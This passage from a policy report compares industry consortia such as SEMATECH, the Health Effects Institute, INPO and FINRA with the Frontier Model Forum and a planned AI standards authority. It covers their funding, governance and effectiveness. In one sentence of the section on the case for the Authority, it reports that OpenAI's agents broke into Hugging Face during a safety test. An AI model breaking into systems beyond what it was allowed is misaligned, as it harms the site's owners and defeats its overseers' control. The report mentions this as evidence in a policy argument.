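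That fell short of the original goal. GAO expected American equipment to match Japan's, but it expected Japanese chipmakers to still have lower costs because more of the chips on each wafer worked. GAO thought the promise of world leadership was unrealistic for a five-year programme with $200 million a year. It also criticised the government for never deciding when its support should end. It doubted that SEMATECH's success would create many American jobs, because its members were building plants abroad and forming alliances with Japanese companies.

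Much of GAO's evidence came from interviews:

- Of 26 supplier executives, 23 said that relations with SEMATECH's members had improved since the consortium adopted guidelines for working with suppliers in 1990.
- Of 19 engineers who had returned from Austin to their companies, 14 rated the experience as valuable or very valuable.
- Executives at ten chipmakers outside SEMATECH reported at most slight benefits to their own companies, with few exceptions, but five of the ten thought it was improving the American industry's position to at least a moderate extent.

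The suppliers received money from SEMATECH and the engineers had worked there for up to two and a half years, so both groups had reasons to be positive. The non-members' answers are more convincing, since those companies had no stake in the consortium and several had reason to resent it. Even so, an opinion that the industry is doing better doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to SEMATECH rather than other causes.

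There is clearer evidence that members used SEMATECH's work. In GAO's 1991 survey, several executives said their companies had started buying more American equipment because of SEMATECH. They also said its technology spread most easily from person to person, which made the engineers whom members lent to it important. This worked only if companies sent good people. William Spencer, who ran SEMATECH from 1990 to 1997, told a National Academies meeting that members had to be persuaded to send good engineers and to reward them when they returned so that competitors wouldn't hire them.

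Intel estimated in 1992 that it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, for an investment in SEMATECH of about $17 million a year. Over five years that investment would total $85 million, so Intel would have got back 2.4 to 3.5 times its money. Intel was an enthusiastic member, and its estimate does not cover companies that gained less.

Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, tried to measure returns more systematically. They took a sample of projects SEMATECH had finished by April 1993, asked members what each was worth to them, and calculated the members' rate of return. The main difficulty was that the companies had never kept consistent records of the benefits, and Flamm and Wang find the estimates "somewhat suspect" for that reason. Some companies declined to guess, and the researchers counted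 their benefits as zero, so the true return to members was probably higher than they calculated. The study did not estimate the return to society, which a taxpayer would want to know.

John Horrigan's doctoral study examined how share prices responded when SEMATECH announced technical successes. Shares in members that both made and used chips, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, rose noticeably, while shares in companies that mainly sold chips, such as Intel, barely moved. This makes sense if better equipment makes chips cheaper to produce and competition passes much of the saving on to buyers. Horrigan also found some evidence that non-members gained, as one would expect after SEMATECH opened up its results.

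### Did members spend less on research?

Irwin and Klenow asked whether SEMATECH made its members do more research or let them do the same research for less money. They tested two explanations of why companies would join:

- Under the commitment hypothesis, members agree to fund research that benefits everybody and that none would pay for alone. Their total spending should rise, by at most their dues of about 1% of sales.
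- Under the sharing hypothesis, members stop duplicating one another's work. They learn as much as before for less money, so their total spending should fall.

The case for a subsidy depends partly on why companies join. One argument is that companies that join to save money don't need public help, but research with wide benefits may never happen without it.

The study covered 71 American companies that financial databases classified as chipmakers, from 1970 to 1993. Six of them had belonged to SEMATECH: Intel, Texas Instruments, Advanced Micro Devices, National Semiconductor, Micron and LSI Logic. On average, members' research and development (R&D) spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards. Non-members' spending rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. These averages could be misleading, though, because many new companies had entered the industry in the 1980s, and young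 companies often have high research costs and few sales.

To correct for this, Irwin and Klenow estimated an equation of this form:

**R&D ÷ sales = a × membership + b × last year's R&D ÷ sales + adjustments for the company, the year and the company's age**

Membership is 1 in years when a company belonged to SEMATECH and 0 otherwise, so *a* measures how much membership changed R&D as a share of sales. The company adjustment removes lasting differences, such as Intel always spending more than most, and the year adjustment removes booms and slumps that affect all companies. Members' R&D fell by 1 to 1.8 percentage points of sales compared with non-members, depending on the method.

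Irwin and Klenow took 1.4 percentage points as the typical reduction in members' research spending as a share of sales. In 1991 the members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion and spent 10.6% of them on research, or about $2.2 billion. By this estimate, they would have spent 12% without SEMATECH, or about $2.5 billion. The difference gives the study's headline result, that SEMATECH cut its members' research spending by about $300 million a year, or 9% of the research spending of all companies in the sample. Irwin and Klenow read this as support for the sharing hypothesis.

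The model behind the hypothesis shows how a consortium can produce such a saving. Suppose 14 members each have $1 billion in sales and pay $10 million in dues, and the government matches the dues, giving SEMATECH a budget of $280 million. If $1 of SEMATECH's research is worth *θ* dollars of a company's own research, each member can cut its own research by $280 million × *θ* and learn as much as before. For a member's total spending to fall by 1.4% of sales, or $14 million, it has to save $24 million on its own research, because it also pays $10 million in dues. That gives *θ* = 24 ÷ 280, or about 0.09. Each dollar of SEMATECH's research would therefore have been worth only about nine cents to a typical member, but each dollar of dues would have given it access to $28 of research, saving it about $2.40 on its own.

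Irwin and Klenow acknowledged several limits. Companies had chosen whether to join, and the company adjustment corrects only for differences that stay the same over time. The method also measures members only against non-members, so if SEMATECH led non-members to spend more, that would appear as a saving by members. When Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 companies, only five replied. Two said that SEMATECH had let them cut their research spending, and three said it had no effect on the total.

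The study's other results were weaker. Members' profits as a share of sales rose by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to other companies. Under the sharing hypothesis, profits should rise only by the amount saved on research, about 1.4 points, so something else was probably helping the members too. The study found no clear effect on investment, and labour productivity varied too much from year to year to support any conclusion.

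### The errors in the study

Flamm and Wang reexamined the same data and found serious mistakes. Many of the 71 companies weren't comparable with SEMATECH's members. Eleven made only simple components such as single transistors, and another 12 were not directly involved in making chips. In one table, Irwin and Klenow had swapped the results for R&D as a share of sales and R&D as a share of assets. They had also misplaced a decimal point, so an estimated fall of about 0.01 points appeared as 1.04.

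The main result partly holds up. When Flamm and Wang gave larger companies more weight and compared members only with other makers of integrated circuits, they found a fall of 1.5 points in the first year. Each year's research budget also depends on the previous year's (*b* in the equation was about 0.34), so the effect grows over time to 1.52 ÷ (1 − 0.34), or about 2.3 points. But when they compared members only with companies that made a broad range of chips, as all the members did, the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Adding 46 companies and five more years of data made the results less precise, perhaps because SEMATECH changed so much. A method designed to remove a known bias in the original showed no reliable effect.

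They also object to the conclusion about subsidies. Suppose two companies each need to spend $60 million on preliminary work and then $50 million on their own product, which will bring in $100 million. Alone, each would lose $10 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $80 million in total and makes a $20 million profit. The companies share research to save money, as in the sharing hypothesis, but total research spending rises from nothing to $160 million. A fall in spending could still be consistent with the commitment hypothesis if the research didn't benefit outsiders very much. Even a company that keeps its discoveries to itself rarely earns their full value to society, so a subsidy may sometimes be justified even if rivals don't benefit.

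Flamm and Wang conclude that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, and that this is little help in judging whether the public money was well spent. This is the more careful reading. A saving of $300 million a year would be a large return on $200 million, but the evidence for the $300 million figure is poor.

### Who deserves credit for the recovery

American chipmakers regained ground in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and many in the industry gave SEMATECH some of the credit. One member told Irwin and Klenow that the consortium was "a key ingredient" in the recovery. Japanese companies were impressed enough to form similar consortia in the mid-1990s.

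The timing makes it doubtful that SEMATECH played a large role in the industry's recovery. Profits began to recover in 1988, when SEMATECH was barely operating and had not settled on its strategy, and new manufacturing processes take years to raise profits. The dollar had also fallen sharply, which made American chips cheaper abroad, and a trade agreement had limited competition from Japan. Demand was shifting from memory chips, where Japanese companies were strongest, towards microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow think these changes may explain most of the turnaround.

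SEMATECH's work on equipment may have mattered more in the 1990s, and it may have kept American suppliers in business when their customers were about to abandon them. Nobody has measured that effect convincingly. Flamm and Wang looked at whether suppliers that cooperated with SEMATECH did more research and found an increase too small and uncertain to rely on.

SEMATECH's standard for success also changed. *SEMATECH and collaborative research* (Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, 1994) describes the original goal of next-generation manufacturing technology as hard to achieve, and the consortium's later work as a shift towards generic technology and the equipment industry. Judged by its 1987 plan, SEMATECH largely failed, but it did better at the work it took on in 1989. The members' ability to change the plan was a strength, but it also makes it easier to call almost any outcome a success.

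### After the federal money

DARPA wanted to end SEMATECH's dedicated grant as early as 1992. It proposed one last payment of $80 million, followed by funding for individual projects that DARPA would choose. SEMATECH's managers objected that this would favour research ten years from use over work that members could apply in two or three. Congress continued the funding, but in 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would soon do without it, and the subsidy ended in fiscal 1996.

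The members then paid more. Flamm and Wang regard this as the strongest evidence that the consortium was worth having, at least to the companies that stayed. It is better evidence than any survey, because the members were now spending their own money and could have stopped. It doesn't prove that the earlier subsidy was necessary, and may even suggest that members would have paid more from the beginning, although in 1987 the consortium had no record and the wrong plan.

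SEMATECH's next big project included foreign companies, which it had previously excluded. Chipmakers wanted to move from silicon wafers 200 millimetres across to 300 millimetres, which have 2.25 times the area and so hold many more chips. Developing equipment for the larger wafers would probably cost more than $10 billion, compared with about $1 billion for the previous size. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change of size by subsidising suppliers, and both had found that the cost outweighed the advantage of going first, so no chipmaker wanted to lead this one.

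In 1995 SEMATECH set up the International 300mm Initiative with 13 companies: six from the United States, three from Europe, three from South Korea and one from Taiwan. The first 18 months cost $26 million, or about $2 million per company. Early plans had called for up to $100 million a year, but the companies chose a cheaper program. The initiative tested suppliers' machines but did not pay to develop them, and members' engineers filled about 90% of its technical posts. It agreed on common standards with a parallel Japanese consortium before anyone built 300mm plants. The industry had used ten incompatible systems for carrying wafers of the previous size, and the two consortia agreed to accept only two for 300mm wafers.

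SEMATECH reorganised as International SEMATECH in 1999, with eight American and five foreign members. Gasworld's *SEMATECH Celebrates 25 Years* reported that SEMATECH's members and partners then made about half of the world's chips.

SEMATECH turned its research plant into a separate for-profit company in 2004, and in 2007 it moved its headquarters from Austin to Albany after New York State offered funding. It declined over the following years, and the State University of New York's Polytechnic Institute absorbed it in 2015. *SEMATECH* (2015), an entry in a directory of consortia, lists the consortium as inactive.

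## Industry bodies formed for safety: air pollution, nuclear power and frontier AI

Chipmakers joined SRC and SEMATECH to get better chips and cheaper research. Other industries have formed joint bodies because their products could hurt people, a motive closer to the Forum's purpose. Owners of American nuclear plants founded one in 1979, and carmakers helped found one for air pollution in 1980. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan one for frontier AI.

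### The Health Effects Institute

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require carmakers to show that their pollution-control devices did not create new health risks. Regulators would not have trusted studies that the carmakers had paid for, and the carmakers had little faith in studies by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulated them. In 1980 the two sides set up the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit in Massachusetts, to fund research that both would accept. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered fired.

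For most of its history, the institute has received half of its core budget from the EPA and the other half from makers of vehicles and engines. In the 2010s each half was roughly $5 million a year.

Equal funding helps because the two funders want different answers. Carmakers would like exhaust to be less harmful than feared, and the EPA, having written strict rules, would like evidence that they were worthwhile. If the institute favoured the carmakers, the EPA would have no reason to keep paying, and the carmakers would be left with research that no regulator believed, which they could have bought without an institute. The same applies if it favoured the EPA. The arrangement protects less against bias on questions that could embarrass both funders, such as a defect in a device that the agency had required and the industry had sold.

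No sponsor has a seat on the board. Sponsors comment on the research plan, but a committee of outside scientists chooses the studies and follows their progress. A separate committee reviews each final report, because scientists who picked a study and watched over it for three years will tend to think well of it. The institute then publishes the report with the reviewers' commentary, whether or not the results suit the sponsors.

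### Checking the Harvard Six Cities study

The institute's best-known work was a check on other researchers' findings. A Harvard team had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In *An Association between Air Pollution and Mortality in Six U.S. Cities* (1993), Dockery, Pope and colleagues compared death rates after adjusting for smoking, education and other individual differences. The rate in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, was 26% higher than in the least polluted, Portage, Wisconsin, with a confidence interval of 8% to 47%. A study of about 550,000 people, based on American Cancer Society data, found a similar association in 1995.

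The EPA relied on both studies in 1997 when it set its first limits on fine particles (less than 2.5 microns across). Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality, but it agreed to open the records to a team the institute would choose.

That team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, compared a random sample of the computer records with the original questionnaires and death certificates. It then repeated the Harvard calculation and got 28% instead of 26%. It also tested whether the result would disappear under other statistical models or after accounting for differences between the cities, such as income, climate and health services. The link between pollution and deaths remained, and the institute published the reanalysis in 2000.

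Some findings were less convenient for the EPA. In the larger study, sulphur dioxide was also associated with higher death rates, and accounting for it weakened the link between fine particles and mortality. The reanalysis therefore supported the original numbers more firmly than it supported the idea that fine particles alone were to blame. The risk was also concentrated among people with less education, which nobody could fully explain.

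Neither the EPA nor the car industry could have persuaded the other by running this check alone. The political dispute continued, and in January 2021 the EPA adopted a rule giving less weight to studies whose underlying data were not available. Critics saw the rule as aimed at research like the Six Cities study. A federal court threw it out within weeks.

Other results have disappointed the regulators. In 2002 researchers funded by the institute found that a setting in standard statistical software had inflated their estimate of the increase in deaths on more polluted days. The corrected estimate was a 0.27% rise in daily deaths for each extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air, down from 0.41%. The institute published the corrected analyses in 2003. In 2015 it reported that rats breathing exhaust from new diesel engines for up to 30 months had no increase in lung cancer, a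 result that favoured engine makers.

The institute has no power over carmakers and doesn't recommend policies. Its studies affect carmakers only when the EPA uses them to set limits. The institute can be a purely scientific body because a regulator can act on its findings.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators made the same mistake with much less harm. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had written a warning about it, but the warning never reached the crew in Pennsylvania.

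After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees attributes the companies' unusual solidarity to the risk that another serious accident at one plant could have turned the public against them all.

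About every two years, an INPO team spends around two weeks at each plant. Some of its members are engineers from other companies' plants. The team watches control-room shifts, follows maintenance crews and asks workers why they do a job a certain way. The visiting engineers are hard to fool because they do the same work, and they also pick up ideas for their own plants. The plant then receives a grade from 1 (best) to 5 based on the team's findings.

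INPO takes the results to the company's chief executive as well as the plant's managers. According to Rees, it also showed the grades, by company name, to all the chief executives at a closed annual meeting. A poor performer therefore faced the other chief executives, whose businesses its plant put at risk.

A bad grade also costs money. The utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they own together. It requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The added premium is probably small compared with the cost of an idle reactor. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, which would bring in $960,000 at $40 each. If a bad grade added $1 million to a year's premium, it would cost about as much as losing one day's revenue.

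The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can impose far bigger losses by closing a plant. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the company's two top executives left in early 1988. Rees concludes that INPO owes much of its influence to the regulator behind it, and the Peach Bottom case supports him. But INPO also told a company's directors that their own executives were the problem, which regulators rarely do.

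### Did INPO make plants safer?

American nuclear plants became more reliable. In 1980 the typical reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times in 7,000 hours of operation, roughly a year's running. By the early 1990s it did so about once. Each of these shutdowns means that equipment failed or somebody made a mistake, though not that there was an accident.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The NRC tightened its own rules after the same accident, and because every operator joined INPO, researchers have no non-members for comparison. Commercial pressure helped later. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked a 10% improvement in operating performance to mergers among reactor owners and the sale of reactors to companies competing in open electricity markets.

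No commercial reactor in the United States has melted down since 1979. About 100 reactors running for 45 years give 4,500 reactor-years. If the chance of a meltdown were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, the chance of having none in that time would be about 1%. At 1 in 10,000, it would be 64%. The record is good evidence that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, but it is too short to show whether INPO reduced the risk from 1 in 10,000 to something lower.

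Davis-Besse is a counterexample. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the cooling water. The leak had gone on for years, and neither INPO on its visits nor the NRC in its inspections had caught it in time.

### The objection about secrecy

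INPO keeps its grades and inspection reports confidential, reasoning that workers talk more freely and executives accept blunter criticism in private. However, people who live near a plant can't find out how the industry rates it, and INPO's successes and failures are hard to check.

The Critical Mass Energy Project, a group connected with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, sued the NRC under the Freedom of Information Act for INPO's reports on safety problems at plants. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled against the group, holding that information a company volunteers to the government stays confidential if the company would not normally publish it, partly because companies would otherwise volunteer less. The Forum makes much the same argument for protecting its members' exchanges.

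Secrecy is easier to defend in nuclear power because the NRC publishes its own inspection reports, which outsiders can use to judge a plant without seeing INPO's. No federal regulator inspects AI developers in this way.

### Hassabis's proposal and the model of FINRA

On July 14, 2026, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test the most powerful AI models before release. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that the United States could set it up as a self-regulatory organisation or a public-private partnership under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

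Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and that Hassabis hoped to have the watchdog running before the end of the year. The watchdog could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the funding, since testing on this scale needs expensive researchers and a lot of computing power.

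His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers, monitors the markets for manipulation and settles disputes. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong. FINRA can fine a firm or expel it, and expulsion generally ends the firm's business with the public.

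The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the markets, supervises FINRA. It must approve most of FINRA's rules, and it hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. This supervision also matters under antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let stock exchanges fix brokers' commissions because the SEC had the power to review them. Without that supervision, competitors who fixed prices this way would have broken the law outright.

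FINRA's predecessor, an association of securities dealers, was supposed to police its own members on the Nasdaq market. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted many large stocks in odd eighths of a dollar. That kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more instead of 12.5, which cost an investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares at least an extra $125. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to police the dealers, and the association agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement. FINRA's board now has more public members than industry ones.

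Several of Hassabis's rivals supported the idea, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella (Peers, *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model's release from its first day.

### How the plan lost its federal overseer

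Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed a joint standards body before Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They wanted federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body. The order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new AI regulation, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

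What remained was a plan for the companies to do it themselves. By late September they had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (the Authority), and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. 李 reports four tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the companies' existing voluntary promises into specific practices
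- deciding who is qualified to audit an AI developer

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some in the group doubted that the Center had the resources to keep up. They wanted tests beyond the government's, but hadn't settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

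The Authority would also decide which models count as frontier models. The group didn't expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or most open-source developers, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. 信報財經新聞's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* describes the planned standards as voluntary, and Stan reports that the companies had set out no enforcement powers.

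| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The Authority, September 2026 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | SEC approves most rules and hears appeals | Federal oversight | None |
| Who takes part | Almost every firm dealing with the public, by law | Frontier developers, voluntarily at first | Membership undecided, standards voluntary |
| Board | More public than industry members | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Unclear |
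| Money | Mainly members' fees | Mostly industry | Unclear |
| Powers over members | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Could coordinate a slowdown | Unclear |

The companies kept FINRA as their model, but the Authority lacks the features that give FINRA its power. A developer could leave without losing the right to sell its models. If the Authority tried to coordinate a slowdown, it would also face the antitrust problem, and it would have no overseer like the SEC to approve its rules.

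The reputations of some people the group considered could make up for part of this. The names it discussed for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser, and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI. Beth Barnes, a possible scientific adviser, heads METR, which tests models for several of the companies, so she would be advising a body that decides who may audit those companies. The group had not formally approached everyone on the list.

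### The White House accord

On September 29, the White House announced a voluntary accord signed by six companies. Zuckerberg described internal risk reviews and outside auditors, and Trump said he expected the companies to be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Duball reports that the accord calls for an independent board-level committee to review reports on each company's controls, and that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

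The accord could give the Authority more to do. If companies have promised outside audits, somebody has to decide what an audit covers and who may carry one out. The accord also brought in Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had resisted a new regulator. But an audit standard written by three of the six signatories might not suit the others. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left important questions unanswered.

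Amodei, who heads one of the Authority's three sponsors, still wants binding law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and would limit how fast developers let AI improve itself. With less than a month of 2026 left, a launch in early 2027 looks more likely than one this year, though the companies may have made progress in private.

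### The "cartel" objection

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post of September 13, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

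Safety rules can hurt small companies even if nobody intends it. If required tests and audits cost $5 million per model, a developer with $20 billion in sales would spend 0.025% of its revenue on each model, while one with $200 million would spend 2.5%. A 30-day wait before release would also hurt a company with one product more than a company with dozens. The large developers would know about these effects when they wrote the rules.

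Cohere has its own interests here. It came last in the 2025 audit of safety frameworks, so a serious standard might require more changes from Cohere than from Anthropic, which came first. If the Authority covers only the most capable models, Cohere may not have to pay for any tests at first. That answers the complaint about cost better than the complaint about participation, because a company whose models are covered later would have had no say in the rules. Hassabis's July plan partly addressed this by giving open-source developers a place on the board, but it is unclear whether the Authority will do the same.

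A different objection concerns the three sponsors' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow down. A leader has the most to gain from rules that keep the current ranking in place but also the most to lose from slowing down, so Anthropic's lead alone doesn't show whether the offer is sincere.

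### The case for the Authority

The main argument for the plan is that no federal alternative exists yet. Congress has not passed a law, and the White House asked the companies to move first. Three developers could agree on tests in months, whereas a new agency would need legislation and staff. Worrying incidents are already happening. During a safety test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code.

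Common rules would also ease the race to the bottom, as long as the closest rivals followed them. If the tests work well, legislators could later write them into law and give a regulator the power to enforce them. The NRC does something similar with nuclear training by accepting INPO's accreditation of plants' programmes.

Differences between INPO and the Authority make the nuclear comparison less encouraging. The utilities founded INPO quickly and without a government seat on its board, as the AI companies want to do with the Authority. But every operator joined INPO, and the NRC could already close their plants. The Authority would start with three sponsors, voluntary standards and no regulator able to shut down a developer that ignored it.

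An anonymous source who had worked with the Forum was also sceptical, according to 李. The source thought that a new organisation might not solve the problem, and that companies and policymakers sometimes create one in response to outside worries.

### What would be left to the Forum

The Authority would take over much of the work that the founders gave the Forum in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* said that further work was needed on safety standards and evaluations. The Forum has since published guidance on outside testing and on how developers set thresholds. If the Authority turns such practices into standards and certifies the auditors, the Forum's guidance becomes background material for the Authority's rules. It could still be useful, because the Forum has already worked out which practices its six members can accept.

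The Forum's clearest remaining role would be its confidential exchange of information about jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Authority's reported tasks include rules for reporting incidents, which the Forum has kept out of, but nothing about warning other developers of a flaw before it causes an incident. There is a good reason to keep the exchange separate from the Authority. Since 1976, American pilots have reported their mistakes to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, so that they don't have to confess to the body that can take away their licences. A developer might likewise be more candid with the Forum than with an organisation that could fail it in an audit. The separation isn't essential, though, since INPO both shares lessons among nuclear plants and grades them.

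The Forum would also keep its own research, such as the laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, and the AI Safety Fund with whatever money remains in it. A grant programme for outsiders doesn't fit easily inside a body that sets standards for the companies that fund it.

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft belong to the Forum but are not among the Authority's reported sponsors, so the Forum may remain their main place to discuss safety with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Forum might find it harder to collect dues from those three, which make up half its members, but losing their executives' and engineers' time would probably be more serious. Few people can write a good test for a dangerous capability, and both the Forum and the Authority would want them.

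## The bodies compared on money, governance, membership and adoption

Six of the bodies described so far have enough of a record to compare. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026 that it was working with its rivals on a standards body. The table omits the planned Authority because it has no published budget or members.

| Body and founding year | Yearly money | Who decides | Who belongs | Best evidence of adoption |
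|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum, 2023 | $3 million, all from members | One director from each member company | Six American developers | Members share a virology test that two of them wrote into procedure |
| Fund, 2023 | About $4.6 million in grants, 2024–2025 | Meridian, then the Forum | No members, eight donors | It paid for that test |
| SRC, 1982 | About $52 million on average, partly government money | Members' engineers, one vote per company | Chip companies worldwide | Companies planned around a roadmap that SRC helped to start |
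| SEMATECH, 1987 | About $200 million, half of it federal | Members' board, with one supplier seat | 14 American chipmakers at the start | Members bought more American equipment |
| Health Effects Institute, 1980 | About $10 million in the 2010s, half from the EPA | Directors from outside the sponsors | The EPA and makers of vehicles and engines | Regulators used its findings |
| INPO, 1979 | Unclear | The nuclear utilities | Every operator of a commercial reactor in the US | Helped force out a utility's top executives |

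### Budgets in 2026 dollars

American consumer prices are about 2.8 times as high as in 1988, when SEMATECH received its first federal money, so its budget of $200 million a year would be about $560 million today. The table converts the other budgets the same way, using prices from roughly the middle year of each period.

| Budget | Original yearly amount | Price adjustment | 2026 dollars | Multiple of the Forum's $3 million |
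|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH, dues and federal money | $200 million | 2.8 | $560 million | 187 |
| SEMATECH, dues only | $100 million | 2.8 | $280 million | 93 |
| SRC, average since 1982 | $52 million | 1.75 | $91 million | 30 |
| International 300mm Initiative, mid-1990s | $17 million | 2.1 | $36 million | 12 |
| Health Effects Institute, core budget | $10 million | 1.4 | $14 million | 5 |
| Fund, grants in 2024–2025 | $4.6 million | 1 | $4.6 million | 1.5 |

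SRC's figure is the least certain because it is based on the assumption that SRC spent the same amount every year. If SRC spent more in recent years, $91 million is too high. The Forum hasn't published its income for the year to June 2026, so the $3 million figure is based on the assumption that six members still pay $500,000 each. The Forum's *Our mission* lists members' fees as its only source of money.

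### Funding intensity

For the Forum, funding intensity means its budget divided by its members' AI revenue, which only Anthropic and OpenAI report in a usable form.

Anthropic had sales of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported another $17 billion for the three months to September. Neither article gives sales for the last quarter of 2025, but they were probably between the previous quarter's $1.4 billion and the next quarter's $4.7 billion or so. Sales for the twelve months to September 2026 would then be $35 billion to $38 billion.

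OpenAI told investors that its revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026) put second-quarter revenue at about $6.7 billion and third-quarter revenue at 2.6 times its level a year earlier, which implies $3.8 billion for the third quarter of 2025. If revenue did not fall from one quarter to the next, OpenAI took in $24 billion to $30 billion over the twelve months through the third quarter of 2026.

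The two companies together therefore had sales of $59 billion to $68 billion, and the calculations below use $64 billion. The sum is a little rough because Anthropic counts its cloud partners' sales of its models as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some channels.

AI sales are harder to estimate for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, because AI is mixed into their advertising, software and cloud sales. An estimate could leave the four companies out or count everything they sell, about $1.4 trillion in their 2024 accounts (for Microsoft, the year to June 2025). Between these extremes, the table includes a case that simply assumes the four together sell as much AI as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Some of Amazon's and Google's AI revenue is also already counted in Anthropic's figure, because both sell access to Claude.

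| Body | Yearly money | Sales it is compared with | Funding intensity | Dollars per $1 million of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH, dues and federal money | $200 million | $10–20 billion | 1–2% | 10,000–20,000 |
| SEMATECH, dues only | $100 million | $10–20 billion | 0.5–1% | 5,000–10,000 |
| SRC | $52 million | $100 billion | 0.05% | 520 |
| Fund, against its four company donors | $4.6 million | $64–700 billion | 0.0007–0.007% | 7–72 |
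| Forum, ignoring the four larger companies | $3 million | $64 billion | 0.0047% | 47 |
| Forum, four larger companies match the other two | $3 million | $128 billion | 0.0023% | 23 |
| Forum, counting all sales of all members | $3 million | $1.5 trillion | 0.0002% | 2 |

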